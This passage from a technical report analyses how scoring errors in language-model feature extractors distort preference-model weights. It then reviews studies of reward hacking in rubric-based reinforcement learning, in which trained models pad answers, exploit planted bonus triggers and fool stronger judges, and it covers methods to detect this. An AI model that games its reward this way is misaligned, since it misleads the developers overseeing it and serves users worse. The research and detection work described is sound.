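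Published reliabilities usually describe single responses, so they tend to overstate how reliable a preference model's inputs are. With standardised scores, the weight in this example would be about 67% of its true value (0.6 divided by the square root of 0.8).

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two responses' scores are independent, but any error they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The simplest way to get the right figure is to score both responses in a few hundred pairs twice and correlate the first set of differences with the second.

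### Weight that passes to a related feature

With two features, an error in one also affects the weight of the other. Suppose people care only about accuracy and not at all about polish, so the true weights are 1 and 0. Accurate responses tend to be polished, and the two true features correlate at 0.7. The extractor scores accuracy with a reliability of 0.6 and polish without error. If both true features have a variance of 1, linear regression gives

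weight on accuracy = r(1 − ρ²) / (1 − rρ²) = 0.306 / 0.706 ≈ 0.43

weight on polish = ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²) = 0.280 / 0.706 ≈ 0.40

Here r is the reliability of the accuracy score and ρ is the correlation between the true features. A reader would conclude from these weights that people value polish nearly as much as accuracy. Standardising both scores changes the weights to 0.56 and 0.40, which are better but still badly wrong.

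Polish gets a weight because it carries information about accuracy that the noisy accuracy score lacks. When two responses have the same accuracy score, the more polished one probably is more accurate, and people will tend to prefer it. The less reliable the accuracy score, the more useful this extra clue becomes:

| Reliability of the accuracy score | Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|
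| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

In effect, the noisy feature is partly missing from the list, and the feature next to it picks up the missing part.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulate 120 summer days in which ice cream sales correlate with swimming pool deaths at 0.49 because hot weather increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the relationship. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales falsely appeared to have a statistically significant effect of their own in 92% of the runs.

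Larger samples make false positives more common because they give the regression more power to detect the spurious effect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 9% instead of the intended 5%. In another, with 30,000 observations and the same reliability, it was 25%, even though the underlying correlations were half as strong. Preference datasets are often at least that large, so a significant weight is very weak evidence that people care about the feature.

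Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliabilities. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to the assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. If the irrelevant predictor has no error, a very bad score for the other predictor is worse than a mediocre one, because the spurious association grows steadily as that score's reliability falls, as in the table.

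Feature lists tend to mix properties that are easy to score with ones that are hard. A program can count length exactly, while extractors are much less reliable on correctness. A large weight on length could mean either that people like long answers or that they like thorough answers and the extractor is bad at recognising thoroughness.

### Systematic error

Suppose the extractor gives longer responses extra credit for factuality, so that s = x + kL, where L is length. If people's true preference is w₁x + w₂L, we can rewrite it in terms of the scores as

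w₁s + (w₂ − k·w₁)L

A regression that includes both features recovers the correct weight on factuality but not on length. With w₁ = 0.3, w₂ = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the fitted weight on length is −0.05, so people appear to dislike length when they like it. The predictions are still perfect, because the error in the length weight cancels the extractor's bias toward longer responses.

The distorted weight becomes a problem when someone edits the model. A developer who considers length irrelevant might change its weight from −0.05 to zero. The reward would then contain a hidden bonus of 0.15 for length, which is 50% larger than people's own preference for it.

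Errors in the preference labels can distort the fitted weights similarly when a language model supplies the labels. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through an example that is easy to adapt to this setting. Suppose half of all responses use bullet points, and the labelling model rates those responses δ/2 too high and the others δ/2 too low. Its average error is zero, but the error has a covariance of δ/4 with the use of bullet points. Since the use of bullet points has a variance of 1/4, the fitted weight on it is too high by δ.

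Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared random and systematic label errors in a simulation of 10,000 patients. A new drug raises the chance of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression. Three simulated annotators read the patients' notes and record who had the side effect:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
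| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the closest of the estimates that are too low, and the two accurate annotators err in opposite directions. These errors are in the outcome, so in a preference model they correspond to wrong labels rather than wrong feature scores. Randomly flipping labels changes the relative sizes of the weights fairly little. When all the weights are small, flipping 15% of the choices shrinks each weight by about 30% and leaves their ratios almost unchanged.

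Yang and Wang found the same problem in real data. In a trial of a literacy programme, human graders' essay scores had given an estimated effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing about social studies. When eight language models each regraded the essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Agreement with the human graders was a poor guide to which estimate to trust. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but gave a fairly small effect. Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the original estimate.

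Irrelevant details in a prompt can produce large systematic errors. Camuffo and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Having the model answer as an investor instead of as the startup's founder shifted its answers by 16 percentage points. Having it answer as an environmental activist shifted them by 69 points from the investor's answers and 85 from the founder's. Adding that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the business model shifted them by about 13 points compared with saying that an unknown person did. All these figures come from a single pair of texts, so they don't establish how large such effects usually are.

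In a preference dataset, the effect of prestige is probably more troublesome than the effect of a role in the prompt. A famous name may appear in only one of the two responses, in which case the error directly changes the difference between their scores. A role applies to every response, so it mostly changes what the feature means.

### The same preferences under two extractors

Go and colleagues fitted their GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL models to the same human choices. If the weights described only what people prefer, the two sets should be nearly the same. These are the weights for nine of the fourteen features on Anthropic's data:

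| Feature | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Understands intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |

The rank correlation between the full lists of weights from GPT-3.5's and Flan-T5's scores is only about 0.27, which could easily be chance with fourteen features. Go and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the order of the weights as "generally consistent, except for a few features". Detail, factuality and specificity hold steady, but considering the context is by far the most important feature in one list and a minor one in the other. People also seem to like readable replies when GPT-3.5 scores the features and dislike them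 when Flan-T5 does.

Random error could account for some of this. If Flan-T5 scores helpfulness less reliably than context, some of helpfulness's weight will shift to context. Random error can even explain the negative weight on readability. In a model with only two features, if they correlate positively and people like both, random error leaves both weights positive. But with fourteen features, some can end up correcting for others, and a positive weight can turn negative.

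A halo effect is another possible explanation. Flan-T5's context score may largely reflect its overall impression of the reply. If so, context would take on the weight that helpfulness has in GPT-3.5's model, and the other weights would describe what matters among replies that make an equally good impression. The most readable of those replies may be the ones that say the least. The context item also uses a reversed scale, which a weaker model could easily misread, and this makes a halo effect more plausible.

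Overlap between features could explain the differences in the table even if both extractors were accurate, because when features are similar, the fit determines only their total weight well. The weights on helpfulness, context, relevance and intent fit this explanation quite well, adding up to 0.35 with GPT-3.5 and 0.43 with Flan-T5. Readability and ease of understanding fit it badly, because they sound almost identical but their weights add up to 0.25 with one extractor and practically zero with the other. Adding weights is only a rough check, but it suggests that the two extractors measured different things for at least one of these two features.

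Newer extractors and more distinct features give steadier results. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) scored 16,940 answers from research interviews and estimated which properties predicted an answer's contribution to the study's findings. They did this with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two rewritten sets of prompts for GPT-5.4. The standardised weight on relevance to the research question stayed between 0.49 and 0.54. The small weights were less stable. The weight on how well an answer can be understood out of context was 0.057 with Gemini and −0.039 with one of the rewritten prompt sets, and both were statistically significant.

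### Averaging and extrapolation

The simplest remedy for random error is to score each response several times and average the scores. If the errors are independent, the average of three scores that each have reliability 0.6 has a reliability of about 0.82, by the formula for averaging raters. In the example with accuracy and polish, this would raise the weight on accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.70 and lower the weight on polish from 0.40 to about 0.21, but scoring would cost three times as much.

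Repeated calls to one extractor rarely have independent errors. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) divides the error in a score into model error, which comes from the model itself, and measurement noise from sources such as random sampling and small changes in wording. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the noise. Suppose the true feature accounts for 0.6 of a score's variance, and model error and noise account for 0.2 each. Averaging three calls would give a reliability of 0.69, and more calls could not raise it above 0.75.

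Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed with each other more than with those of trained observers. Combining the models, either by requiring a unanimous vote or by giving more weight to those that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned. Student learning is much further removed from the text being rated than the quality of a single response is, but the result is a reason not to assume that a panel of models will correct scoring errors.

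Simulation extrapolation estimates what the weights would be without random error by adding more of it. As *Measurement errors in control risk regression* describes the method, researchers refit the model on data with increasing amounts of simulated error, trace how the estimates change, and extend the curve back to zero error. For a feature with a true weight of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, the ordinary fit gives a weight of 0.80. Doubling the error variance gives 0.67, and tripling the variance gives 0.57. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.97 at zero error.

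The method requires knowing how much error the scores originally contained. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that researchers without validation data can assume an error variance from the literature or from expert knowledge. Estimating an extractor's error variance from repeated calls would correct the weights too little, because the variation between calls leaves out model error.

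Ivey and colleagues used simulation extrapolation to correct the weights for scoring errors, with Krippendorff's alpha as the measure of reliability. The unstandardised weight on relevance to the research question rose from 0.922 to 1.320. Dividing the original weight by 0.69, GPT-5.4's agreement with people on this feature, gives a similar result of 1.34. The weight on spontaneity (whether an answer goes beyond the question) fell from 0.093 to 0.002, and the weight on relevance to the interviewer's immediate question fell from 0.081 to 0.040. This is the same pattern as in the accuracy and polish example, where minor features receive weight that should go to a major one. However, GPT-5.4 also scored each answer's contribution to the findings. Any error that affected both that score and the relevance score would make the two look more closely related than they are, and adding independent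 noise can't correct for it.

### Using one extractor to correct another

A second extractor can correct attenuation without anyone knowing the size of the error. Suppose extractors A and B both score the same feature, with independent errors. Economists would call B's score an instrument for A's. The corrected weight is

Cov(s_B, y) / Cov(s_B, s_A) = w × Var(x) / Var(x) = w

The ordinary formula divides by the variance of A's score, which includes A's error, while this one divides by the covariance between the two scores. The covariance includes only what the scores share, which is the true feature if the errors are independent.

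*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applied the method to scores for how much AI could help with the tasks in different occupations. In a regression on wages, the coefficient was 0.080 with scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone and 0.100 when scores from Claude Sonnet 4 were the instrument.

The answer of 0.100 is right only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful for two models from one company. Espinal Maya recommends using models from the same family because their scores agree better. On a small set of tasks, the two Claude models correlated at 0.77 with each other but only at 0.41 and 0.31 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. But related models may agree so well partly because they make the same mistakes. If a quarter of what two extractors share is error, the "corrected" weight is still only 75% of the true one. With tens of thousands of preference pairs, a less closely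 related extractor would usually be the better choice, provided it measures the same property.

Canen and Enamorado avoid the need for a second model by building two measures from independent parts of the original data. When they reanalysed a study of gendered language in German parliamentary speeches, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%. Their method removes only measurement noise, so it treats the model's average score as the quantity to be measured. Applied to an extractor's factuality scores, it would estimate how people respond to the extractor's average score, rather than to factuality itself. If the extractor scores "Robots" as false on average, the corrected weight will still reflect that score.

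These calculations are for linear regression. In a logistic preference model they are approximate, for the same reasons that simple division by the reliability is.

### Correcting with a human-scored sample

Human scores for a small sample can reveal systematic errors as well as random ones. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, developed one such correction for medical data, where a language model extracts facts from patients' records and a survival model uses them. The first step is to predict each human score from all of the extractor's scores together. In the accuracy and polish example, with a large sample, this would give

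true accuracy ≈ 0.43 × accuracy score + 0.40 × polish score

true polish = 0 × accuracy score + 1 × polish score

Each fitted weight in the preference model is a mixture of the true weights, w₁ and w₂, in these proportions. The fitted weights were 0.43 and 0.40, so

0.43w₁ + 0w₂ = 0.43

0.40w₁ + 1w₂ = 0.40

The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the true weights. For a single feature with random error, the method reduces to dividing the fitted weight by the reliability.

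This correction requires more than the usual accuracy figures. Sondhi shows that two extractors with identical precision and recall can bias the weights differently, because the bias depends on how the errors in one feature relate to the other features. The correction also assumes that, once the true features are known, the extractor's errors carry no information about the outcome. Preference data can easily violate this assumption. If confident prose raises both the extractor's factuality scores and the annotators' preference for a response, responses with inflated scores will win more often than their true factuality would predict. Adding confidence as a feature would help.

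Sample size also limits the method. Fourteen features require 196 proportions, and a few hundred human-scored pairs are too few to estimate them all accurately. The method suits a model with a handful of features, or a group of related features that a developer particularly wants to interpret.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods that require fewer assumptions about the errors. The first is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The basic idea is to estimate the bias on a sample that has both extractor and human scores, then subtract it from the result for the full dataset. Suppose the extractor's scores give accuracy a weight of 0.43 across 20,000 pairs, and that on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs they give 0.45 while human scores give 1.02. The corrected weight is 0.43 + (1.02 − 0.45) = 1.00.

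The second method is design-based supervised learning, also published in 2023, by Egami and colleagues. Researchers randomly choose which responses humans will score, using probabilities they set and record. They can pick responses with a rare fault more often, as long as each one counts for less in the correction. The correction is valid because of how the responses were sampled, so researchers don't need to know why the extractor makes mistakes.

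Both methods treat the human scores as correct, but if people can't score a feature reliably, no human-scored sample will establish what its weight should be. If the extractor's scores are poor, the corrected weights will be hardly more precise than weights fitted to the human-scored sample alone. According to *Beyond Hard Labels*, this precision also depends on the form of the extractor's scores, and keeping its probabilities for every possible answer can give better results than keeping only the most likely one.

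### Predicting choices and explaining them

A developer who only wants to predict choices should usually keep the shrunken weights, because the best prediction discounts a score that is partly random error. In the accuracy and polish example, the fitted weights of 0.43 and 0.40 leave 29% of the variation in people's true liking unexplained. Applying the true weights of 1 and 0 to the same noisy scores would raise the error to 67% of that variation.

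This holds only while the extractor and the responses stay much the same. If the extractor improves, the old weights will be too small for the features it now scores more reliably, so the model will need refitting even if people's preferences haven't changed. If polish and accuracy no longer went together in new responses, the 0.40 weight on polish would make the model's predictions worse.

Corrected weights are needed for editing a model as well as explaining it, because a developer who changes a weight is acting on a belief about what people value. Suppose the developer in our example decides that polish deserves no reward and sets its weight to zero. The weight on the accuracy score stays at 0.43, but a regression on accuracy alone would have given it 0.6. Removing polish has therefore also removed some of the credit for accuracy, and every other feature in the model now counts for relatively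 more. A developer who instead raised the weight on polish, believing that people want it, would be rewarding something people don't care about.

It is safer to correct the weights first, decide how to change the corrected weights, and then calculate the matching weights for the noisy scores. The last step can use Sondhi's proportions in reverse. If a developer wants a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on polish, the weights for the noisy scores are again 0.43 and 0.40. These weights are the best for picking out accurate responses from a set like the original data. They are riskier in a reward that a language model will train on, because the model can learn to write polished responses that are no more accurate.

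## What happens when a model is trained on the scores

Scoring errors do more harm once a developer uses the scores to choose responses or train a model. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring response, and a response is more likely to score highest if the extractor has overrated it.

### Selection favours overrated responses

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and their true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, and its reliability is 0.6. The score's variance is then 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, and its standard deviation is 1.29. The highest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages 1.77 × 1.29 = 2.28 above the mean.

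Taken at face value, that score implies a gain of 2.28 standard deviations of true quality. The real gain is 0.6 × 2.28 = 1.37, because on average only 60% of a score's distance from the mean is real. The other 0.91 is error. Choosing from 256 responses raises the winning score to 3.65 and the real gain to 2.19. Random error of this kind reduces the gain from selection, and averaging several scorings recovers some of it, but choosing from more responses still helps.

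A rare systematic error can make choosing from more responses harmful. Suppose the extractor is otherwise perfect, but 1% of responses contain a phrase that earns a bonus large enough for any response with it to outscore any response without it. When choosing from 16 responses, the phrase usually doesn't appear, and the average gain is about 1.5 standard deviations. With 256, at least one response contains the phrase 92% of the time, and the average gain falls to about 0.8.

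Reinforcement learning can make the phrase itself more common. In the usual setup with rubrics, the model writes 8 or 16 responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. After hundreds of steps, an error that once affected 1% of responses can affect nearly all of them. Researchers say a model is reward hacking when it learns to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

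With named features, this can happen because the extractor scores a response as having a feature it lacks, or because the list omits something that matters, even if the extractor scores every listed feature correctly. A better extractor helps only with the first problem.

### Credit for features that are absent

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that an extractor judged the response to satisfy. Unlike a preference model's weights, these weights came with the rubrics and were not fitted to people's choices.

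In each domain, one run used a weak extractor, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses on the same items but were not used in training. The first three rows of the table compare each extractor with the majority of these judges before training.

| | Medicine, weak | Medicine, strong | Science, weak | Science, strong |
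|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False acceptances | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| False rejections | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong share of new credits during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The error rates are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often a credit is wrong. The reference judges gave the untrained model only about 25% of the available credit in medicine. If 25% of items were really satisfied, about 36% of the weak extractor's credits were wrong before training began (10.3 / (25 − 6.8 + 10.3)), compared with about 18% of the strong extractor's.

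For the last row, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 training steps. They took the items that the extractor credited at each check but not at the previous one, and calculated the share that all three judges rejected. This share grew under the weak extractor but showed no upward trend under the strong one. Using larger models did not prevent this increase. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

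The 65% applies only to new credits, not to the whole reward. The share would also rise if genuine improvement ran out, because errors would then make up more of the new credits. Improvement did run out in the medical run with the weak extractor, where the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the same run peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, while the run with the strong extractor peaked at 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

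Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the extractor gave credit for something the response did not state. In the rest, it accepted a related claim, or just the right general topic, instead of the specific claim the item required. The weak extractor made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

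The reference judges can also be wrong. They agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of items, but their unanimous rejections matched medical and science experts' verdicts barely better than the strong extractor's did. All three judges may have wrongly counted some of the same items as correct.

### False acceptances and false rejections

If errors are random, false acceptances and false rejections should do equal harm in theory. Suppose an extractor wrongly credits a share a of the responses that lack a feature, and wrongly rejects a share r of those that have it. Responses with the feature earn 1 − r on average and those without it earn a, so the difference that training can learn from is

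1 − a − r

With a at 0.1 and r at 0.2, the difference is 0.7, and swapping the two rates changes nothing.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and programming. Random errors mostly slowed learning, although in some setups they also lowered final accuracy. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Random false acceptances did slightly more damage than random false rejections. With the difference above fixed at 0.3, a model trained on programming tasks scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

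The effects of false rejections and false acceptances differ much more when the errors are systematic. A false rejection withholds reward from a good response, so the model learns more slowly or learns to avoid the rejection. For example, when a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A false acceptance lets the model get reward without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

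For a feature that describes a fault, the reverse is true, because missing the fault raises the score. An extractor that misses fabricated references is therefore more dangerous in training than one that sometimes flags genuine ones.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases to see when a model would learn to exploit them. They added a bonus for particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format, one at a time, on two datasets. A small model learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally did so sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good responses, probably because training reinforced the two together. An error that correlates with quality can therefore be among the first a model learns to exploit, even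 though it may look harmless in a preference dataset.

### What the list leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong extractor shows what can happen when most of the grading is right. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. The same three judges, when they could not see the rubrics, preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show why:

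| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, and less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of the first group that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the longer responses made more claims, including more false ones. These patterns are consistent with the model learning to include more without learning to be right, but they don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

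The judges who didn't see the rubrics were still asked to rate conciseness and count false claims, so they were bound to notice padding. A different prompt might have produced a less lopsided verdict, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the prompt.

Rewarding even a sensible feature can encourage padding. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined a mathematics reward that gave credit for visible effort, such as checking and correcting one's work. The trained model repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its work in 48.1% of its responses to one set of competition problems. They then tied each rubric item's score to a single step of the solution and kept these scores separate from the reward for a correct answer, which reduced the share of such responses to 26.5%.

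### How a sum rewards the easy items

Even when a rubric includes the most important item, a model can fail that item and still score well, because a weighted sum lets points from easy items make up for the loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "My baby has a fever". A model trained on a medical rubric answered with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

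The researchers first measured the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on rubrics like those used in training, and the other column is the score on physicians' criteria withheld from training.

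| Reward | Coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, responses 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Grouped items, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

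Grouping helps because an easy item adds nothing to the score unless the other items in its group are also met. But even the best grouping recovered only about two fifths of the loss, because the group scores are still added together. One overall score did as well as the best grouping, which is awkward for anyone who wants named features because a single score has no separate weights to inspect or change.

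The preference models in this report are also weighted sums, so they have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that extractors often accept an item when only part of it is satisfied. A group is a large compound item, so grouping may lead to the same error. A developer could instead grade the items separately and multiply the results, much as Mu and colleagues did with their safety propositions.

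The collapse did not occur in every domain. On similar tests in other domains, the weighted sum lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised them by 16.0 in writing, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Using a stronger extractor has the most direct support as a way to limit the fall in quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, though they trained each setup only once. A stronger extractor may not help if the model learns to fool strong judges too. Gupta and Joshi describe one study where training against extractors that reason before grading produced responses that also fooled the more capable judge used for evaluation.

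The obvious fix for a one-sided rubric is to add items that penalise padding and factual drift, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not test. The closest evidence is from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which uses failure conditions that each cancel a whole group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. With these conditions, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, whereas under the plain sum it raised the reward by 0.3. But training without them lowered the physicians' score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Limiting length helped even less, so a penalty on padding should target useless content instead of counting words. The penalty will also reproduce the extractor's mistakes, as the sycophancy that remained in Gaebler and colleagues' models showed.

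Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a response that satisfies every item on a rubric but contains a serious defect. One example correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. This raised accuracy on nine sets of preference pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%, while the number of items per rubric hardly changed. Asking the model to describe possible defects without writing a response raised accuracy only to 71.7%.

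Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. The researchers call this indirect evidence about reward hacking because they measured general quality, not exploitation. The same attack should work on a fixed feature list. A developer could ask a model for the worst response that still scores well on all fourteen of Go and colleagues' features.

Another approach varies the rubric items during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignored about 30% or 50% of each rubric's items at every step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt so that their scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one item then raises the score only some of the time. The method worked better when it dropped similar items together, because if two items reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the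 time, both are missing only 25% of the time.

Late in training, a stronger judge rated models trained on only some of the items up to 3 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science than models trained on every item. Their scores still fell well below their peak. In science, the largest model lost 16.4 points with half the items dropped, compared with 21.5 with every item in use. Stopping early would have helped far more, because the run on every item peaked at 67.5, while the run with half the items dropped averaged only 57.4 late in training. But developers need a trustworthy judge to know when the peak has passed and training should stop.

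Auditing with judges that don't see the rubric can reveal an incomplete list, but the result depends heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. A developer who consulted only one judge would have been confident in the result whichever judge they used, so people have to do some of the auditing.

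### The 2023 result on overoptimisation

Go and colleagues found that fourteen fixed features resisted overoptimisation better than a black-box model did. Their finding doesn't conflict with the later results, because they used best-of-n selection, which only picked from replies written by a model that never changed.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the extractor. The chance that at least one of 256 replies contains it is about 2.5%, so best-of-256 would rarely find it. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs generated roughly a million replies over five passes through the data. At one in 10,000, the trick would turn up about 100 times, and training would make it more common each time it earned a high score.

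Another difference is that Go and colleagues used one short list with fitted weights for every prompt, while the later studies used a separate rubric for each prompt and did not fit the weights. A short fixed list has fewer items to exploit, but Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that generic items are the easiest to satisfy with a template, and a trick that satisfies one of them will work on every prompt. The 2023 result is therefore reasonable evidence for using named features to select replies, but very weak evidence that those features would withstand reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues' experiments are also closer to the 2023 setting, because they used a single round of selection and imitation.

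### Signs to watch for during training

The clearest warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while a stronger judge's score on separate prompts stalls or falls. In one of Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical runs, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training extractor's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. The trend matters more than the size of the gap, because a judge that is merely stricter will produce a gap from the start. Checks should also start early, since in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of one set of runs.

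Several cheaper signs are visible in the responses and item scores:

- Responses grow quickly or run into the output limit, as every late response did in one of Yang, Guo and colleagues' science runs.
- The same headings, openings or disclaimers appear on unrelated prompts.
- Scores rise on items that reward content but not on items that penalise errors.
- The stronger judge rejects a growing share of newly credited items.
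- The model's word choices become more predictable, although Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on this as a sign of healthy training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need a judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. With the weak extractors, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the reference judges' peak. With the strong extractors, they kept converging almost to the end, even though judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model. The check can therefore show when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but it doesn't measure the rubric's quality.

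Comparing responses across a training run can reveal tricks that aren't visible in any single response. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language model agent that compares early and late responses, without access to the planted bonuses. It detected all six exploited biases, and its best version missed the estimated starting periods by a total of 11 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six biases. Each run contained only one planted bias, but an ordinary extractor has many. People should therefore still regularly read some of the highest-scoring responses before looking at their item scores.
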